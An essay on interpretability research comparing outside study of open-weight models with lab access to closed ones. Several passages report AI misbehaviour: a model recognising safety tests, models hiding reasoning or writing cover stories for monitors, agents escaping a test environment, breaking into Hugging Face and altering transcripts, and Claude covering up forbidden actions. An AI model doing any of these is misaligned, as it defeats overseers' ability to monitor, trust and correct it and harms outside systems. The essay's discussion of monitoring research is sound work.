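*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

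The last column below converts the rise in each family into an average for each doubling of model size.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 18% |

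The direction is the same in every family, so in that respect the small models are a good guide to the large ones, but the rate differs between families. Applying Granite's rate to the smallest Gemma would predict about 43,000 neurons for the largest Gemma, when the true figure is 286,000.

The study also qualifies Goodfire's result that the model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons. Tigges and colleagues left one block of neurons untouched because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that block, the figure under Goodfire's rule rose to about 18%. A full explanation of a single token in a large model may therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each neuron has only one job, which these results don't test.

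Olah claims that large models differ in kind, and neuron counts don't test this because they change gradually with size. The ability to recognise a safety test is closer to what he had in mind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

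A toy model has no representation of a test, so nobody could have found this problem in one. The case involves only one model, though, so it doesn't show how large a model must be for the problem to appear.

### Are toy problems worth solving?

The DeepMind team uses the Sonnet case to argue for a change of priorities. It had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now it picks problems that bear directly on the safety of powerful AI and checks its progress on measurable tasks. It doesn't consider toy models, or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, generally useful for research. The team says these models are so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It accepts that projects on such models can be great but wants them to meet a higher standard.

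In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) makes a similar complaint while defending the field. Potts urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not "only toy problems" that illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will find a use for it. One of Potts's examples is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people detected and fixed the problem without identifying any circuit. But Potts also asks for "really deep theoretical work", and a toy model with known features is one of the few places where researchers can check a theory completely.

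The record of sparse autoencoders partly supports the critics. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them. It predicted that classifiers built from their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the Sonnet case, the autoencoders did no better than the simpler method of subtracting a direction. The team still rates them highly for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. An idea that Elhage and colleagues developed with five features and two dimensions has therefore led to a useful tool, though it falls well short of the complete understanding that many people had hoped for.

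*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also makes a good argument for small models. It says that when a model is far from future systems, most findings about it are valuable mainly because they show which methods work. By that reasoning, today's frontier models are stand-ins for future systems too. For researchers unsure what future AI will look like, the paper suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different designs, such as superposition.

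Critics replied that the DeepMind team was giving up too much. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by their expected impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measurable tasks crowd out understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, so when researchers judge it against less demanding methods that ignore a model's insides, the projects that survive are those that beat the benchmark, whether or not they explained anything. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy that kind of work.

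Researchers have begun to run practical tests of the neuron-based approach, of the kind the team wants. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models' behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

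## The case for open-weight models studied outside the labs

Olah suggested in 2021 that a few organisations could train large models once and let many people study them. Companies that publish their models' weights now make this possible, and some of those models are very large. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had a business reason to publish the weights. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days, and that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own chips.

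Anyone with enough hardware can study the internals of an open-weight model and publish the results without asking permission, as Cammarata did with Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3. But the hardware is a real obstacle. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5,600 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 of the best GPUs of 2021.

### Months behind the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that puts old and new ones on one scale. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the release of the first public proprietary model that scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

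Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version of GLM, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

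The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

These figures are all below Olah's one to three years, but they only measure the lag behind models the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from the summer of 2026, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Adding that to Raschka's three months puts the best open-weight model six to nine months behind the best internal one, which is close to the lag Olah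 estimated in 2021 for separate safety teams inside the labs.

Open-weight models are also capable enough to do dangerous things. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is worrying, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, but it also means outsiders can study what happens inside a model while it writes an attack.

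### Checking one another's work

When a lab reports a finding about a closed model, other researchers can question its reasoning but can't repeat the experiment. With an open-weight model they can do both. The debate over Cammarata's essay moved quickly because the model was public, which let inneratom-ai correct Goodfire's estimate of how many neurons a model needs.

The Jacobian lens, the forerunner of the J++ lens, shows how much a method can gain from outside work on open-weight models. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and invited comments from outside experts. The collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes a comment from Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, who repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model, as a university group could also have done. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace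 Paper*, which Anthropic also commissioned, describes the lens as useful but limited, and mainly as a source of hypotheses about why a model behaved strangely.

The original lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text and weights them equally, so very noisy positions spoil the average. Outside researchers developed the R-lens, which uses a different rule for tracing influence back through the network. The J++ lens, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses that improvement too. As Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain, it also sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The fellowship team released its lenses along with the code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts other ready-made Jacobian lenses that anyone can load.

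Anthropic has shared a second tool in the same way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. Outsiders couldn't have done that audit, but they can use the method because the team released its training code and trained versions for popular open models.

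Outside researchers also have less to lose by publishing bad news. In his speech at the Vatican, published by Anthropic as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, faces pressure from geopolitics, pride and ambition, as well as pressure to make money and stay at the research frontier. "We need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing," he said. He asked churches, scholars, governments and others to scrutinise the labs, but didn't suggest moving interpretability research out of them. Still, critics who doubt a lab's account of how models work are better informed if they can examine a model themselves.

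Working outside a frontier lab doesn't guarantee independence. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Outside researchers also depend on companies such as Moonshot and Amazon to keep publishing weights.

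### Does an open model explain a closed one?

Much of the safety value of outside research depends on whether findings about open models also hold for closed ones. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested one version of this question by comparing eleven models from the open-weight Llama and Qwen families and the closed GPT and Gemini families. They measured whether the models gave similar answers and whether the same parts of a text led to those answers.

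The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, the team recorded the model's log-odds, which is the logarithm of its probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". The team then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. If a model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, its log-odds are about 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes the split to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall to about 0.4, so the sentence had an effect of 1.8.

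Log-odds are useful because they depend on the model's internals in a simple way. The last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, *z*, and every possible token has a list of its own, *u*. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for the token, written *z · u*. To turn a score into a log-probability, it subtracts a constant, *C*, that is the same for every token. The constant cancels out in the log-odds:

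log P(yes) − log P(no) = (z · u_yes − C) − (z · u_no − C) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

Someone who sees only the two probabilities learns how far *z* points in the direction that separates "yes" from "no", but nothing about its components in other directions.

The team measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to another model's numbers. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for the effects of deleting sentences. Models that agreed on an answer often relied on different sentences to reach it.

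Pooling all the questions partly explains the difference between those two figures. If two models both tend to answer correctly, their log-odds fall into a "yes" group and a "no" group, which raises the r² for predictions even if their confidence within each group differs. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for deletions. For only the questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 and 0.428. On questions that both models got right, the deletion effects agreed better than the predictions did.

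Agreement about deletions is still moderate, but it was also moderate among the open models alone, with a median of 0.399. The closest match, at 0.826, was between two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. If closely related models generally match this well, labs have an advantage, because they can study an earlier version of the model they care about, while outsiders have to use one from another family.

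Attention patterns, which record how much a model draws on each earlier token, were a poor guide to whether two models work alike, though people sometimes use them that way. The open models' patterns were very similar, with a median r² of 0.904, but the attention an open model gave a sentence explained about 0.1% of the variation in what deleting that sentence did to a closed model. Inside the open models, deleting a sentence moved *z* by similar amounts (0.843), but how far the movement pointed towards "yes" or "no" was much less consistent between models (0.201).

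Some explanations did carry over from an open model to a closed one. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question or answer was right 63% of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how well an open model stands in for a closed one on the behaviour they are studying.

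The study covers only classification tasks, in which a model chooses from a few fixed answers. It compares the effects of changing the input, not the models' circuits, so two models with an r² of 0.4 might share many circuits or few. The team had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because they don't give users probabilities. The study counts six closed targets, but only three of the eleven models are GPT or Gemini. The other three targets are apparently large Llamas that the team ran through a hosting service because it lacked the computing power.

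That left five models whose internals the team could compare, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Most of the study's open-weight models dated from 2024 and were nearly two years old when the paper came out in June 2026. New open-weight models may be only months behind the frontier, but research on them can still fall within Olah's range.

### What only the labs can inspect

Some questions are about a particular model or event and can't be answered by studying a different model. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards these questions. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was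 "thinking" when it did so. Research on Kimi K3 might explain how models come to do such things in general, but it can't establish why Claude did them in a particular incident.

Another reason is that models increasingly reason without writing down their reasoning. Besides the change in Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly. Outsiders can invent and test such a monitor on an open model, but only the developer can test whether it works on a closed one.

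Outsiders know least about the models that labs haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who say that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. They also say that the most advanced of these models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

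But labs don't always use the access they have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the published reports, the investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. As far as those reports show, nobody examined the model's internals, which only OpenAI could have done. Henry adds that the tools may not have been ready, since DeepMind's interpretability team has said that most existing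 techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning.

Developers also have their models' training data and checkpoints, which outsiders often can't get even when the weights are open. Fully open models come with both, along with the training code. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the best-known examples, but they are much smaller. The largest in inneratom-ai's study had 7 billion parameters, one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

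Better tools could make up for some of the missing data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave theirs to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

### Giving outsiders deeper access

A company can let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed doing this through structured access, which would be similar to the way physicists use CERN. The company would keep the weights on its own computers, and approved researchers would use an interface that allows more than the public one. A researcher might ask for the activations at one layer, or for the model's answer with one neuron set to zero, and get back only the result.

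*Model access for third-parties* argues that giving outsiders the same models as lab employees might do more good than increasing the staff of outside organisations tenfold. It lists five possible causes of an access gap, starting with the one its author expects to be most severe:

1. The lab never releases its best models, or shares them only with partners such as the military.
2. The lab releases them months after its own staff start using them.
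3. Public versions have safeguards that refuse some legitimate research requests.
4. High prices or usage limits prevent outsiders from running a model as much as insiders do.
5. Only insiders can train the model further or otherwise adapt it to their own tasks.

The essay also explains why a fixed delay could become a greater disadvantage. In one forecast it uses, the best AI of June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it perhaps twice as fast. By May 2029, the speedups are 1,700 times and 84 times, so the same three months would leave outsiders 20 times slower than insiders. The author thinks this overstates the problem, because outsiders will do more of the work that AI speeds up less. Even so, if progress accelerates, a three-month lag in open-weight models will also create a larger gap in ability than it does now.

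That argument is mostly about using models to do research faster. A commenter on the essay distinguishes this from studying the models themselves, which requires other kinds of access, such as being able to train them further, inspect their internals, and write the start of their replies. An interpretability researcher with unlimited text access to Claude Fable 5.2 couldn't trace its circuits, but could use it to speed up work on the circuits of Kimi K3.

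The same commenter argues that most people who join a lab to be near the best models will probably not be at the leading company when safety work matters most, because only one company will be in the lead. Even that company might restrict its strongest model to a small group of employees. Lab researchers therefore have their own reasons to want outsiders to have good access.

Labs today mainly offer access for using and testing models. Commenters on the essay report that OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, for an evaluation before its release. Apollo Research, another group that evaluates models, had no version of Claude Fable without the restrictions on AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both let vetted organisations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, and a European Union code of practice says evaluators should get versions with minimal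 safeguards. As the commenters describe them, none of these arrangements includes access to a model's activations. OpenAI gave users some token probabilities with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it gives none with the GPT-5 family.

Companies have reason to be cautious about offering an interface for further training, which could leak trade secrets or help people misuse a model. The commenter who distinguished using models from studying them expects this obstacle to shrink, because companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees as models grow more powerful. They will therefore have to build interfaces that are safe even in the hands of an adversary, and could then easily let some outsiders use them too.
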